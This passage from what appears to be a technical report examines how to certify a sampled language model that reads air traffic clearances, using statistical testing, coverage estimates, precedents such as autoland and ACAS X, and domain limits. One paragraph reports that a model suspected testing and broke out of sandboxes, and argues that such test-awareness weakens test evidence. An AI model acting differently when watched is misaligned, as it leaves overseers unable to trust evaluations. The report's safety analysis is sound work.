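[Σₓ *D*(*x*) (1 − *q*(*x*))ᵐ]ⁿ

Every reader in the next table has an overall failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, so a test with 95 percent confidence should pass each one only 5 percent of the time.

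| How the reader fails | Chance of passing 1,000 recordings, 30 runs each | Chance of passing 30,000 recordings, one run each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always, on 1 clearance in 10,000 | 90% | 5% |
| Half the time, on 1 clearance in 5,000 | 82% | 5% |
| 1 time in 100, on 1 clearance in 100 | 7% | 5% |
| 1 time in 10,000, on any clearance | 5% | 5% |

Running each recording 30 times can replace collecting more recordings if the reader's errors are spread thinly over all clearances, but it fails badly if they are concentrated on a few. The team doesn't know which kind of reader it has, particularly when it has seen no errors. It is safer to count recordings instead of runs, but 1,000 recordings without an error support a limit of only 3 in 1,000, thirty times weaker than the requirement. With greedy decoding or a fixed seed, all 30 runs of a recording are identical, so the repeats add no evidence.

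Repeated runs still show how unstable the reader is on a single clearance. Recordings, like runs, can be related to one another. If 30,000 clearances come from 40 controllers, and the reader has trouble with the accent of one controller in a hundred, the test may well include no such controller. Bishop and his co-authors give a similar warning about road vehicles, where treating successive miles as independent is only an approximation.

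### Estimating what the tests have not shown

An error count doesn't measure how much of the reader's behaviour the team has yet to see. For ordinary code, a coverage tool lists the lines that never ran. The nearest equivalent for a sampled model is the probability that the next run will produce something no earlier run produced. One minus that probability is sometimes called statistical coverage.

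A simple estimate is named after the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, and Alan Turing, who had the idea during the Second World War. If *N* runs include *f*₁ kinds of outcome that occurred exactly once, then

chance that the next outcome is of a new kind ≈ *f*₁ / *N*

Suppose the team plays one very noisy recording 20 times and gets these levels:

| Level written | 240 | 250 | 340 | 210 | 140 |
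| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of runs | 9 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Two levels occurred only once each, so the chance that the next run gives a sixth level is about 2 in 20, or 10 percent, and the statistical coverage is about 90 percent. This estimate comes from comparing each run with the other 19. Only the run that gave 210 and the run that gave 140 had levels that did not appear among the others, so 2 of the 20 runs would have been new to someone who had seen the rest.

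The team can apply the same estimate to inputs. Suppose it sorts its 30,000 test clearances by type (a plain descent, a descent with a correction, a level in metres and so on) and finds 30 types that occur exactly once. About 1 clearance in 1,000 will be of a type the test didn't include. That is ten times the reader's permitted failure rate, so the team should worry about how the reader handles untested types, even if all 30,000 tests passed.

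This can partly replace structural coverage, since the team can use it to tell that its tests are incomplete. But it doesn't identify what is missing, and the new outcome may be acceptable. The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind of outcome. If every difference in wording counts, a free-text summary will almost always be new and the coverage will be close to zero, so the team needs a rule for grouping outputs as well as one for accepting them. When no kind occurred exactly once, the formula estimates the chance of a new kind as zero, but there may still be kinds the tests haven't found.

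### RoMA and gRoMA

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes basing a legal certificate on statistical testing. A public authority sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the system must withstand. The developer then uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to show that the system's failure probability stays within the limit. The tools don't need access to the model's weights, so an outside body could repeat the test.

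RoMA works on classifiers, which choose one of a fixed set of labels and give each label a confidence. Levy and Katz introduced it in *RoMA* (2021), using a network that recognises objects in small pictures. It takes these steps:

1. Choose one input that the network classifies correctly.
2. Make many randomly disturbed copies of it, for example 1,000, none of which differs from the original by more than a set amount.
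3. Run the network on each copy and record the highest confidence that it gives to any wrong label.
4. Use a standard statistical test, Anderson-Darling, to check whether these confidences follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). If they don't, rescale them with a formula called the Box-Cox transformation and check again. If they still don't, stop and report a failure of the method.
5. From the mean and standard deviation, calculate how often a wrong label's confidence would exceed a threshold, such as 60 percent.

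In one of Levy and Katz's examples, the confidences averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so about 4 percent of disturbed copies should exceed it, which gives the input a robustness score of about 96 percent.

RoMA can estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in the sample. A thousand tests without a failure support an upper limit of only 3 in 1,000 on the failure rate, but a normal distribution fitted to the same thousand results can be extended to arbitrarily small probabilities. This extrapolation is also the method's main weakness. A probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to six standard deviations from the mean, while the largest of a thousand normally distributed values usually lies only a little more than three from it. The Anderson-Darling test can detect a poor fit where there are data but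 can't check the curve beyond them, although Levy and Katz hold that it guarantees the soundness of the scores. Levy and Perl themselves warn that random sampling may miss a narrow region of catastrophic errors, so that an unsafe system is certified.

gRoMA extends the method from one input to a whole category. In *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023), the tool draws a set of inputs from the category, skips the ones that the network already gets wrong, runs RoMA on the rest and averages the scores. It thus measures how well correct answers survive disturbance, and leaves out the errors that occur without any. The network in the experiment misclassified 6.3 percent of its ordinary test pictures, yet aeroplanes scored 99.91 percent and the worst categories 99.52. A clearance reader that always misheard one phrase could get an excellent score, because the tool would skip every recording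 that contained it.

The last step puts an error margin on the average with Hoeffding's inequality. For *n* independent scores between 0 and 1, the chance that the average overstates the true value by *t* or more is at most

exp(−2*nt*²)

The experiment used 100 pictures per category and a margin of 5 percentage points. The unmodified formula would allow a 61 percent chance of an error larger than that margin. The reported chances are below 0.2 percent because the calculation assumes the scores lie within five standard deviations of their average, a range taken from the same data.

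Levy and Perl write that the inequality lets a developer calculate in advance how many samples a limit of 10⁻⁹ requires at 99 percent confidence, but they don't give the number. With a margin of 10⁻⁹ and scores anywhere from 0 to 1, the inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, while the zero-failure bound requires 4.6 billion. For the clearance reader's limit at 95 percent confidence, the inequality requires 150 million and the zero-failure bound requires 30,000. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative. It is a poor choice for rare failures because the required sample grows with the square of 1/*t*.

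### The comparison with exact results

As evidence that RoMA is accurate, Levy and Perl cite a comparison with Exact Count, an algorithm that calculates the true failure rate by dividing up the whole input space. They say the two methods agree to within 1 percent on networks small enough for an exact answer, such as the roughly 300-neuron networks of the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu.

The comparison in *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) supports less than that. Exact Count ran out of time after 24 hours on all five ACAS Xu networks. RoMA gave them scores between 97 and 99 percent in under 16 minutes, but there were no exact results to check those scores against. The agreement between the two methods comes from six small artificial networks with true failure rates between about 10 and 95 percent. On the most reliable of the six, RoMA estimated a failure rate of 9.6 percent,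 and the true rate was 10.6. An error of one percentage point is respectable when the failure rate is about one in ten, but it is a hundred times the clearance reader's entire limit.

The same work tried RoMA on language models, but only on two versions of BERT that label film reviews as positive or negative. When the researchers replaced words with similar ones, the confidences followed a normal distribution for 82 percent of the sentences with one version and 75 percent with the other. When they introduced typing errors, the confidences failed the normality test even after the transformation, but RoMA's estimates were still close. Its score for the better version was 94.44 percent, while checking every possible single-letter error gave 94.61 percent.

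Levy and Perl accept that a score can't support a certificate unless it is normally distributed. They suggest narrowing the range of disturbances until the distribution becomes normal, or checking every case. Narrowing is risky because typing errors would be left out only where the mathematics fails, and people will still make them. Checking every case is possible for single-letter changes in a short sentence, but not for radio static.

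RoMA's pass criterion also doesn't account for sampling. It counts a disturbed input as safe if no wrong label exceeds the confidence threshold, which makes sense when the system always returns the label with the highest confidence. In the earlier example at *T* = 1, the reader gives flight level 250 a probability of 0.114, far below the 60 percent threshold, so RoMA would count a pass. But a reader that samples its output writes 250 on about one run in nine. Its failure rate is the total probability of all wrong answers, which the team should add up directly. Free text also has no fixed list of labels to compare.

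Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with a car's emergency braking system and a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, but report no measured failure rate or sample size. The proposal's first stage is its better part because it makes the authority publish the acceptable failure rate before anyone runs a test, so a later test can prove the certificate wrong. This stage would work equally well with the plain zero-failure bound.

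### When the tests stop resembling use

Every bound so far holds only for clearances drawn in the same way as the test set. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about ordinary programs in 1993. The same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and nobody knows how to convert one site's reliability figure into the other's. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, accounts for this by letting the chance of a catastrophic failure per mile vary with driving conditions.

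Levy and Perl suggest something similar for their braking system, a risk budget that gives each condition its own limit, weighted by how often the condition occurs. For the clearance reader, an invented budget might look like this:

| Condition | Share of clearances | Limit, wrong levels per 10,000 | Error-free tests needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear radio | 90% | 0.5 | 60,000 |
| Heavy static | 9% | 4 | 7,500 |
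| Similar call signs on the frequency | 1% | 15 | 2,000 |

The weighted total is 0.96 per 10,000, just inside the overall limit. The test is more than twice as long as before, but it lets the team recalculate the total for a different mix of conditions without testing again. If the airline moves the reader to a region where 30 percent of clearances have heavy static and 69 percent are clear, the total rises to 1.7 per 10,000, and the same reader no longer meets its requirement.

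A budget covers only the conditions that someone has listed, and small changes of wording are easy to leave out because people barely notice them. Levy and Perl cite work by Gabriel Stanovsky and colleagues in which minor changes to the form of a harmful request, but not its meaning, switched leading language models between refusing and complying 5 to 20 percent of the time. A test set in which every controller says "descend flight level" may give little information about how a system handles "make your level".

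Updates to the model are harder to handle than changes in the traffic. If the team retrains the reader to correct one error, weights change throughout the model, and the 30,000 passes are evidence only about the old version. Levy and Perl require a new certificate after any material update. Zhao, Salako and their co-authors show how evidence about an old version can count towards a new one, but the assessor must be able to say how the two failure rates are related. With conventional software, a programmer can often argue that a small correction won't affect the rest of the program. Bishop and his co-authors doubt this for machine learning, where repairs may just move the failure rate up and down.

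The team can't reuse the old recordings either. Once it has studied the failures and trained the model to avoid them, those recordings no longer give an unbiased estimate of the new version's failure rate. Each release needs new recordings, so a supplier that updates its model every month would need 30,000 new transcribed clearances each time.

A large language model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test, a difficulty that Littlewood and Strigini had no reason to consider in 1993. Help Net Security, in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026), reported that Anthropic's model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. If a model can distinguish tests from real use, passing even a million tests bounds only its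 failure rate in tests.

A model that only turns radio calls into five fields seems unlikely to do this deliberately, but a cruder version of the problem could easily arise. If actors record the test clearances in a studio, or a program adds the static, the recordings may share features that real ones lack, and the model may do better on them for that reason alone.

The best protection is probably to test on real traffic. The airline could install the reader, let it process every clearance, and store its answers without showing them to the pilots. At ten clearances an hour, one aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year would collect 30,000 in a year, and a hundred aircraft would collect that many in four days. Four days would be too short, because they might include no thunderstorms, no military exercise, and only the controllers on shift that week.

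## Random and machine-generated behaviour that is already certified

Regulators already approve several systems whose behaviour is partly random or whose decisions were generated by a computer, and each approval shows what evidence they required. These precedents are relevant to a team that offers a regulator 30,000 error-free clearances as statistical evidence that its software works. Such a team may expect the regulator to object that certification requires correctness and leaves no room for chance.

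### Automatic landing

An automatic landing system follows a radio beam to the runway and lands the aircraft. Its software draws no random numbers, but the touchdown point varies because the wind, the errors in the beam and the weight of the aircraft differ from one landing to the next. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) sets limits on the touchdown instead of requiring the same spot every time, and the accompanying guidance states how often a landing may exceed them.

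| Event | Acceptable probability, all variables varying as expected | The same, with one variable at its worst value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Touchdown less than 60 m past the start of the runway | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Touchdown too far along the runway | 10⁻⁶ (beyond 823 m) | 10⁻⁵ (beyond 914 m) |
| Outer wheels more than 21 m from the centre line | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Load above the structural limit | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
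| Wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground first | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

The applicant shows compliance by analysis, for example by simulation, and then validates the simulation with flight tests. Engineers usually use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a program repeatedly draws values for wind, beam error, weight and other variables from their distributions, computes the resulting landing, and records where the wheels touch down. By the zero-failure formula, showing that a limit of 10⁻⁶ is met takes about 3 million simulated landings.

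Flight-test programmes have typically included 100 landings. On their own, 100 good landings would support a failure rate limit of only 3 in 100, so they are used to check the simulation. Suppose the simulation predicts that the aircraft touches down 450 m along the runway on average, with a standard deviation of 75 m. If the distances follow a bell curve, the 823 m limit is almost five standard deviations from the average, and about 3 landings in 10 million will exceed it. A hundred flights can confirm the average to within about 8 m and the standard deviation to within about 7 percent. Even with agreement that close, a standard deviation 7 percent larger would raise the probability of exceeding 823 m to 1.7 in a million, which is more than the rules allow. The flights therefore can't show compliance without the physics in the simulation, and a sensible designer leaves some margin.

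EASA also limits how far applicants can extrapolate from the flight tests by simulation. The test aircraft should fly in the full steady wind for which the applicant wants approval. If that wind doesn't occur during testing, four landings in at least 80 percent of it may be enough, provided that they match the simulation and the system still has control to spare. A flight demonstration at an elevation of 5,000 feet can support approval up to 8,000 feet. EASA gives no credit for simulation at 11,000 feet or above.

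This evidence is convincing for two reasons that have little to do with the number of runs. First, small changes in the wind generally produce small changes in the touchdown point, so landings in conditions between those tested are usually predictable. Second, the regulator publishes acceptable models of wind, turbulence and wind shear, so applicants don't have to justify their own from scratch. In the notation used for the clearance reader, the regulator supplies *D*(*x*).

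A variant covers landings that a pilot flies by hand with guidance on a head-up display. Where total wind strength is the most critical factor, an applicant may have 80 approaches flown in a simulator at the limiting wind. The pilot may abandon up to 20 percent of them, and an approach abandoned safely doesn't count as a failure.

### Hardware random number generators

Unlike an automatic landing system, which has to cope with unwanted randomness from outside, a hardware random number generator is meant to be random, because cryptographic keys are useless if an attacker can guess them. It takes its bits from a *noise source*, often an electronic circuit with small, unpredictable fluctuations.

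The American rules are in Sönmez Turan, Barker and colleagues (2018), in *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation*, known as SP 800-90B and issued by the US standards institute NIST. The quantity they regulate is min-entropy, which measures how well an attacker does by always guessing the likeliest value:

*H* = −log₂(probability of the likeliest value)

A fair coin has a min-entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time has 0.74.

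The applicant must explain how the entropy source works, where its unpredictability comes from, and why its distribution doesn't drift over time, and must also state how much entropy it provides. An accredited laboratory then estimates the entropy from at least a million consecutive samples. The lowest figure, including the applicant's own, is the one that counts, so good test results can't raise the applicant's claim.

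In the restart tests, which come next, the source starts 1,000 times and supplies 1,000 samples after each start. The samples go into a table with one row per start. Samples that look random along a row may be predictable down a column if the source begins in nearly the same way each time. Validation fails if the estimate from either the rows or the columns is less than half the earlier estimate. A software generator that always restarts from the same seed would fail because it would produce 1,000 identical rows, even if each row looked random.

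The source must also test itself for as long as it operates. One of the two approved continuous tests looks for a value that repeats too often. For a claimed entropy *H* per sample and an acceptable false-alarm probability *α*, it raises an error after *C* identical samples in a row, where

*C* = 1 + (−log₂ *α*) / *H*, with the fraction rounded up

With *α* = 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, a source with a claimed entropy of 1 bit per sample has to stop at 21 identical bits in a row, and the biased coin at 29. These tests catch only gross failures, and some bad bits may already have left the device when the alarm sounds. Sönmez Turan and colleagues accept both weaknesses so that the tests can run continuously with few resources.

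Germany's scheme puts more weight on explanation. Its guideline for physical generators, AIS 31, has been in force since 2001, according to *Overview of AIS 20/31* (Schindler, 2023), and BSI, the German information security office, published the current technical reference in September 2024. The central evidence is a *stochastic model*, which describes the noise source mathematically and lets the evaluator derive a lower bound on the entropy. The American rules allow such a model but don't require one. One permitted claim for class PTG.2 generators is a min-entropy of at least 0.98 per bit, which means that an attacker guesses each bit correctly at most 50.7 percent of the time.

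*Bridging the Gap Between Standards on Random Number Generation* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by American and German officials, explains the reason for the model. Statistical tests that treat the source as a black box "can only serve as a sanity check". They can disprove a claim about entropy but never establish one. For example, the fixed-seed generator's output can pass every black-box test of a single sequence, even though its entropy is zero for anyone who knows the seed.

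The American scheme is in use despite practical problems. The test laboratory UL (2019) complained that the restart check rejects some correctly working sources far more often than intended, and that almost no commercial source could meet the requirement for the same entropy in all expected conditions. According to NIST's *Entropy Validations*, makers who submit a cryptographic module for federal validation have had to justify conformance to SP 800-90B, where it applies, since November 2020. Intel has documented an entropy source of this kind, with built-in continuous health tests, for a range of its Xeon and Core processors.

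So certifiers can assess a component whose output nobody can predict. But they assess the distribution of a random bit generator's outputs, and no single output can be wrong, since 20 zeros are as legitimate as any other string of 20 bits. A generative program can sample correctly and still produce a wrong output, such as flight level 250 when the controller said 240.

### Processors with randomised timing

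Aircraft software must deliver correct results on time, so engineers need an upper limit on how long each program can run. This limit is hard to find on modern processors because they keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. A program slows down when two pieces of data it needs keep displacing each other from the cache, and whether this happens depends on where the data is stored in memory. Engineers commonly measure the longest run they can provoke and add a margin, typically 20 percent, that is based on experience and has no mathematical justification.

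The European project described by Cazorla, Abella and colleagues, in *PROXIMA* (2016), proposed to make the hardware random on purpose. If the cache places data at random on every run, a thousand test runs sample a thousand layouts, and the engineer no longer has to find the bad ones by hand. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Randomise the parts of the processor that vary a lot, and force the others to their slowest speed during testing.
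2. Time the program in about a thousand runs, group the results into blocks and keep the longest time in each.
3. Check statistically that these maxima are independent and follow one distribution.
4. Fit a curve from extreme value theory, the mathematics that hydrologists use for rare floods, and read off the time that a run will exceed with a probability of, say, 10⁻¹².

The trial application was an Airbus program that provides a backup estimate of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Its longest observed run was 5 percent longer on the randomised processor than on an ordinary one. The 10⁻¹² bound was 8.5 percent above the longest run on the randomised processor and 14 percent above the longest on the ordinary one, which is less than the customary 20 percent margin. *Measurement-Based Probabilistic Timing Analysis* (Wartel, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2013), an earlier avionics study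 also co-written by Airbus engineers, reported bounds at most 3.8 percent above the longest run on a comparable ordinary processor.

These figures are limits per run, so they must be multiplied by the number of runs per hour to give an hourly limit. A program that runs ten times a second runs 36,000 times an hour, so 10⁻¹² per run allows about 4 × 10⁻⁸ overruns per hour. To reach 10⁻⁹ per hour, the engineer would have to read the curve at about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per run, when it is based on only a thousand measurements.

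Reineke, in *Randomized Caches Considered Harmful in Hard Real-Time Systems* (2014), argued that ordinary caches were preferable with the analysis techniques then in use. One of his reasons was that tests can miss rare layouts that slow the program. If one random layout in a million makes the program much slower, a thousand test runs have a 0.1 percent chance of including it, and a curve fitted to runs without it won't reflect the slowdown. In service, at ten runs a second, the layout would occur about every 28 hours. Abella, Quiñones, Cazorla and colleagues replied in 2015, pointing to methods for finding such layouts in advance. They also acknowledged that randomness seems to clash with the "strictly deterministic view" of time-critical systems.

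Reineke seems to have been right about the rare layouts. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean (2019), in *A Survey of Probabilistic Timing Analysis Techniques for Real-Time Systems*, found no practical solution that could guarantee trustworthy results for realistic programs. They add that software that rearranges its own code and data while running may use an untested layout, which many industries would not accept.

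An external certification authority positively assessed an early railway safety concept that used the method at SIL 4, the highest safety integrity level. In 2015 other researchers outlined the argument that a certification case would need. Neither is an approval of a finished product, and Cazorla and colleagues noted that safety standards at the time did not provide for probabilities attached to software. More recently, *Physics-Bounded mmWave Sensing for Schedulable, Privacy-Preserving Human Pose Estimation* (2026) used the method and presented its own timing limit as a measured, high-confidence bound and expressly not as a proof.

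That is discouraging for the clearance reader, because randomised timing was the easier case. Only the duration of a run was random, not the program's answer.

### ACAS X

The fourth precedent is ACAS X, the successor to TCAS II, the system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. TCAS II follows rules that engineers devised. For ACAS X, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory described the problem mathematically and had a computer work out the advice. ACAS X makes no random draws in flight.

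They began with a probability model of how two aircraft may move over the next second, including pilots who respond late or not at all. They then gave each undesirable event a cost, very high for a near collision and low for an alert. The cost of giving advice *a* in situation *s* is

*C*(*s*, *a*) = immediate cost + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × (lowest cost available in *s*′)

where *s*′ runs over the situations that could follow. The computer starts at the moment when the aircraft are closest, where the costs are known, and works backwards. The results fill a large table of situations and advice.

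As an invented example, suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 1 and an alert a penalty of 0.01, and the system chooses the option with the lower expected penalty. If the probability of a near collision is 0.004 without an alert and 0.0005 after a "climb" alert, the expected penalty is 0.004 for silence and 0.0105 for the alert, so the system stays silent. If the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.002, the expected penalties are 0.03 and 0.012, so the system tells the crew to climb.

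RTCA and EUROCAE published the standard for the airliner version in 2018 as DO-385 and ED-256, and the FAA approves equipment built to it under a technical standard order, TSO-C219. An equipment maker loads the standard table instead of computing its own, develops the surrounding software in the conventional way, and shows that the equipment gives the expected advice in a standard set of test encounters.

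The evidence for the table itself came from simulations, followed by flight tests. Its developers simulated very large numbers of encounters, based on models of real traffic, and compared the results with those of TCAS II. They counted near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. When the simulations showed too much risk or too many needless alerts, they adjusted the costs and recomputed the table.

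Like the clearance reader's weights file, the table holds a great many computer-produced numbers that appear in no requirement. Unlike a weight, each entry belongs to one describable situation, and anyone with the model and the costs can recompute it. A reviewer can therefore ask whether a single entry is correct, a question that makes no sense for a single weight. Researchers can also compare the entries with a mathematical account of safe flight. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues did this in 2015 with a version still in development, and found encounters where its advice conflicted with their safety theorem.

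The neural networks that researchers often test under the name ACAS Xu are experimental compressions of such tables. The approval of ACAS X for airliners does not cover them.

### The clearance reader beside the four

| System | What is random or generated | Form of the output | Model behind the evidence | Failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic landing | Wind, beam errors, loading | A few distances, loads and angles | Flight physics and published wind models | A stated limit exceeded |
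| Random number generator | The output | Bit strings of fixed length | Physics of the noise source | Too little entropy |
| Randomised timing | The time taken | One duration | Cache design and extreme value theory | A missed deadline |
| ACAS X | The decision table | One piece of advice from a short list | Motion of two aircraft | A near collision |
| Clearance reader | The weights, and the draw of each token | Five fields | Exact for the draw, none for the mishearing | A value the controller did not say |

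Certification can therefore accommodate randomness, at least for landings and random numbers. All four systems have few output dimensions, a physical or mathematical model of the randomness, and a definition of failure that two assessors would apply in the same way. But none of them is a program that may answer the same input correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next.

The clearance reader does fairly well on two of the three criteria. Its output is five short fields, provided something stops it from adding more. Its failures are also clear, but only on the ground, where there is a transcript.

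The difficulty comes from the model, not the sampling. The program computes every probability before it draws, so the team knows the random part of the reader better than anyone knows the noise in a circuit. The team lacks a theory of when the network will give the wrong level a high probability. Engineers can use aerodynamics to predict a landing in a wind that no test pilot met, but they have no comparable science for predicting how the network will interpret an accent it has never processed.

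For static, the team could perhaps use the same method as for landings. A program could add simulated noise to clean recordings, and the team could validate the results against real noisy recordings. Wrong levels would be too rare for a useful comparison, but the probability given to the correct level is continuous, like touchdown distance, and can be measured for every recording. If those values agreed across a few hundred matched pairs, the team could place some trust in the simulated static.

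That trust would be justified only for static. No published model describes how controllers phrase their clearances, and a small change in wording may change the scores a lot.

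## Limiting the domain of use and checking each output

The team has no theory of how the network will interpret an unfamiliar clearance, but it can reduce what it has to prove. It can limit the conditions in which pilots may use the reader and make no claims about how it performs outside them. It can also add a *checker*, a separate component that tests each output while the system runs and blocks any that break a stated rule. Makers of real equipment face the same choices. According to AIN's *Collins Maps Automation Push for Flight Deck, ATC* (2026), Collins Aerospace is developing a system that transcribes radio calls for pilots to read and play back. The company could not give a firm date for putting it into service because that depends on certification.

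### Writing down the domain

EASA calls the operating conditions of a whole system its operational domain. It reserves the term operational design domain (ODD) for a more detailed version that applies only to the learned component. Carmakers use ODD for the system-level conditions, so the term can mean different things in different standards.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) presents both domains as tables of parameters. The ODD must give each parameter's range and its distribution, meaning how often each value occurs. One of EASA's objectives requires the applicant to trace ODD parameters to their counterparts in the operational domain. For the clearance reader, "busy airspace in any weather" might become a range of noise levels, a range of speaking rates and a limit on the number of instructions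 in one call. A reviewer can follow those links in the ordinary way.

The team then judges its test data against the ODD. A test set is complete if it has examples from every part of the ODD, and representative if it has them in the proportions that occur in service. A single set is rarely both. Suppose heavy static and a corrected level occur together in 1 clearance in 100,000. A random sample of 30,000 clearances has a 74 percent chance of containing no such case. If the team adds such recordings on purpose, the set becomes more complete but less representative. The team therefore needs a random set to measure the failure rate and a separate set to cover the parts of the ODD that the random set misses.

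### Dividing the domain into cells

EASA asks for test data that cover the whole ODD but doesn't prescribe a method. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes one and tries it on VerticalCAS, an experimental collision-avoidance system with five inputs. The method divides each input's range into bins. The other aircraft's relative altitude, for example, runs from −1,500 to 1,500 feet in 100 bins of 30 feet. A cell is one combination of bins, and there are about 55 million cells. A cell counts as covered once a test falls inside it.

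Stefani and colleagues can skip cells in which a near collision is physically impossible. The aircraft in this study climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, so in ten seconds it can close a vertical gap of at most about 533 feet. With ten seconds left, another aircraft more than 633 feet above or below can't come within the 100 feet that count as a near collision. The team also drops encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart. These two rules cut the grid from 192,000 cells to 76,416. The team's existing data, nearly 2 million rows, covered only 2,001 of the remaining cells, or 2.62 percent. A program listed the uncovered cells, which engineers can turn into new tests.

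That list does part of the job of structural coverage for code by showing the team where its tests have gaps. But most of the reduction came earlier, when the researchers narrowed the scope from 55 million cells to 192,000 by giving the other aircraft's vertical speed and the system's previous advice one bin each. Even full coverage of the smaller grid would therefore provide no evidence about encounters with a climbing aircraft. Stefani and colleagues also point out that a covered cell shows only that a test took place there, not that the system behaved correctly.

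### An ODD for the clearance reader

An invented ODD for the clearance reader might begin like this:

| Parameter | Declared range | Bins | How to place a call in a bin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strength of the voice above the noise | 5 to 30 decibels | 5 | Measure the audio |
| Speaking rate | 100 to 250 words per minute | 5 | Estimate from the audio |
| Instructions in one call | 1 to 5 | 5 | Count them in a transcript |
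| Airspace | 40 named control centres | 40 | Look up position and radio frequency |
| Accent | Unclear | Unclear | No agreed scale |
| Wording | Standard phraseology and common variants | Unclear | No agreed scale |

The first four rows give 5,000 cells, which is manageable for a team that must collect 30,000 recordings anyway, but the last two rows are a problem.

A label such as "accented controller English" covers very different material. Chung (2026), in *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs*, trained speech-input language models on public recordings of air traffic radio. The best word error rate was 1.18 percent on simulated calls by ten non-native speakers and 16.70 percent on real Czech-accented traffic. The two experiments also differed in training data, noise and speakers, so the gap can't be used to identify which parameter the ODD should contain.

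Many wrong words in a transcript are harmless. *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (2025) reports that language models accurately identified speakers and their intentions from transcripts with fairly high word error rates. An error in a flight level is more likely to do harm, because the level depends on two or three digits that the rest of the call seldom repeats.

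Wording is harder still to put on a scale. Stefani and colleagues exclude purely categorical parameters unless someone can map them to an ordered scale. A team could draw up categories of wording by hand, but two teams would probably draw them differently. In Chung's experiments, the model and the human annotators disagreed even about short standard calls. The annotators had split one call into the command "report passing" and the value "one three thousand feet". The model put "passing" with the value, and the scoring program counted an error. The model matched the annotators on every call sign, command and value in only 21 of 56 test calls. Chung attributes much of the shortfall to labels of this kind.

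Even an agreed set of categories would leave out phrasings nobody has thought of. A controller might say, "Northair 214, come down to two four zero, or two three zero if you can make it by the coast." The team can estimate how often new types of clearance will turn up, but it can't write test cases for them in advance.

### Inputs from outside the domain

The operator of a delivery robot can keep it indoors when it snows, but a pilot can't decline to receive a clearance because its wording is outside the reader's ODD. The controller doesn't know that the ODD exists. The ODD protects people only if the system detects calls outside it and stays silent.

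For noise and airspace, a conventional program can do this by comparing a measurement with a limit. Unusual wording requires a learned detector. In *SCOPE*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built one into a system that compares a controller's instruction with the pilot's readback, the repetition that confirms it. A small network turns each exchange into a list of 768 numbers. The detector measures how far this list is from those of the most similar training examples and labels the exchange "unknown" if the distance exceeds a threshold. The threshold was 0.76, and the distance averaged 0.14 for familiar exchanges and 1.06 for unknown ones.

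That is a clear separation, but the unknown exchanges were mostly unlike readbacks, such as questions and requests for clarification. Deng and colleagues found that correct and incorrect readbacks still overlapped, because changing a single digit barely alters the sentence. The same would probably apply to the clearance reader. A distance measure might flag the controller who mentions the coast, but it wouldn't help much when static turns "four" into "five".

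Detection can still be worthwhile. Suppose 1 clearance in 1,000 has wording outside the ODD, and the reader gets the level wrong in a fifth of those. Those clearances add 2 wrong levels per 10,000 clearances, which is twice the total limit. If a detector stops the reader from giving a level on 90 percent of them, they add only 0.2 per 10,000. The team would have to measure the detector's 90 percent rate on odd phrasings it didn't use to set the threshold.

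### Restricting the input and the output

One could reply that air traffic controllers use a standard phraseology rather than free language, so the ODD could admit only calls that follow it. A program with a fixed grammar would accept "descend flight level two four zero" and reject the sentence about the coast.

Such a program can examine only the transcript, after the model has interpreted the audio. If the model transcribes "two four zero" as "two five zero", the transcript is still standard and the program accepts it. Simple rules also did badly when Deng and colleagues tested handwritten patterns on 1,140 exchanges, partly real and partly synthetic. They took correct readbacks from Chinese air traffic and altered some of them to make incorrect, incomplete and non-standard ones. A fifth category, "unknown", held real exchanges that weren't readbacks. The patterns put 25.61 percent of the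 exchanges in the right category, while labelling every exchange "correct" would have scored 48 percent.

Restricting the wording before anyone speaks works much better. In some airspace, controllers send clearances by data link, as digital messages from a standard list, and a conventional program can display them exactly. But the clearance reader is then unnecessary. It is useful because controllers still talk, and they are most likely to depart from standard wording when something unusual happens.

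The team can restrict the output more cheaply. Before each draw, the program sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to one. This is called constrained decoding, and it guarantees that the reader writes exactly five fields. The program can also use the situation. Suppose the aircraft is at flight level 300, the controller has said "descend", and the model gives the earlier probabilities at *T* = 1. Level 340 would be a climb, so it can't be right. There are several ways to deal with it:

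| Treatment of 340 | 240 shown (correct) | 250 shown | 340 shown | Nothing shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% | 0% |
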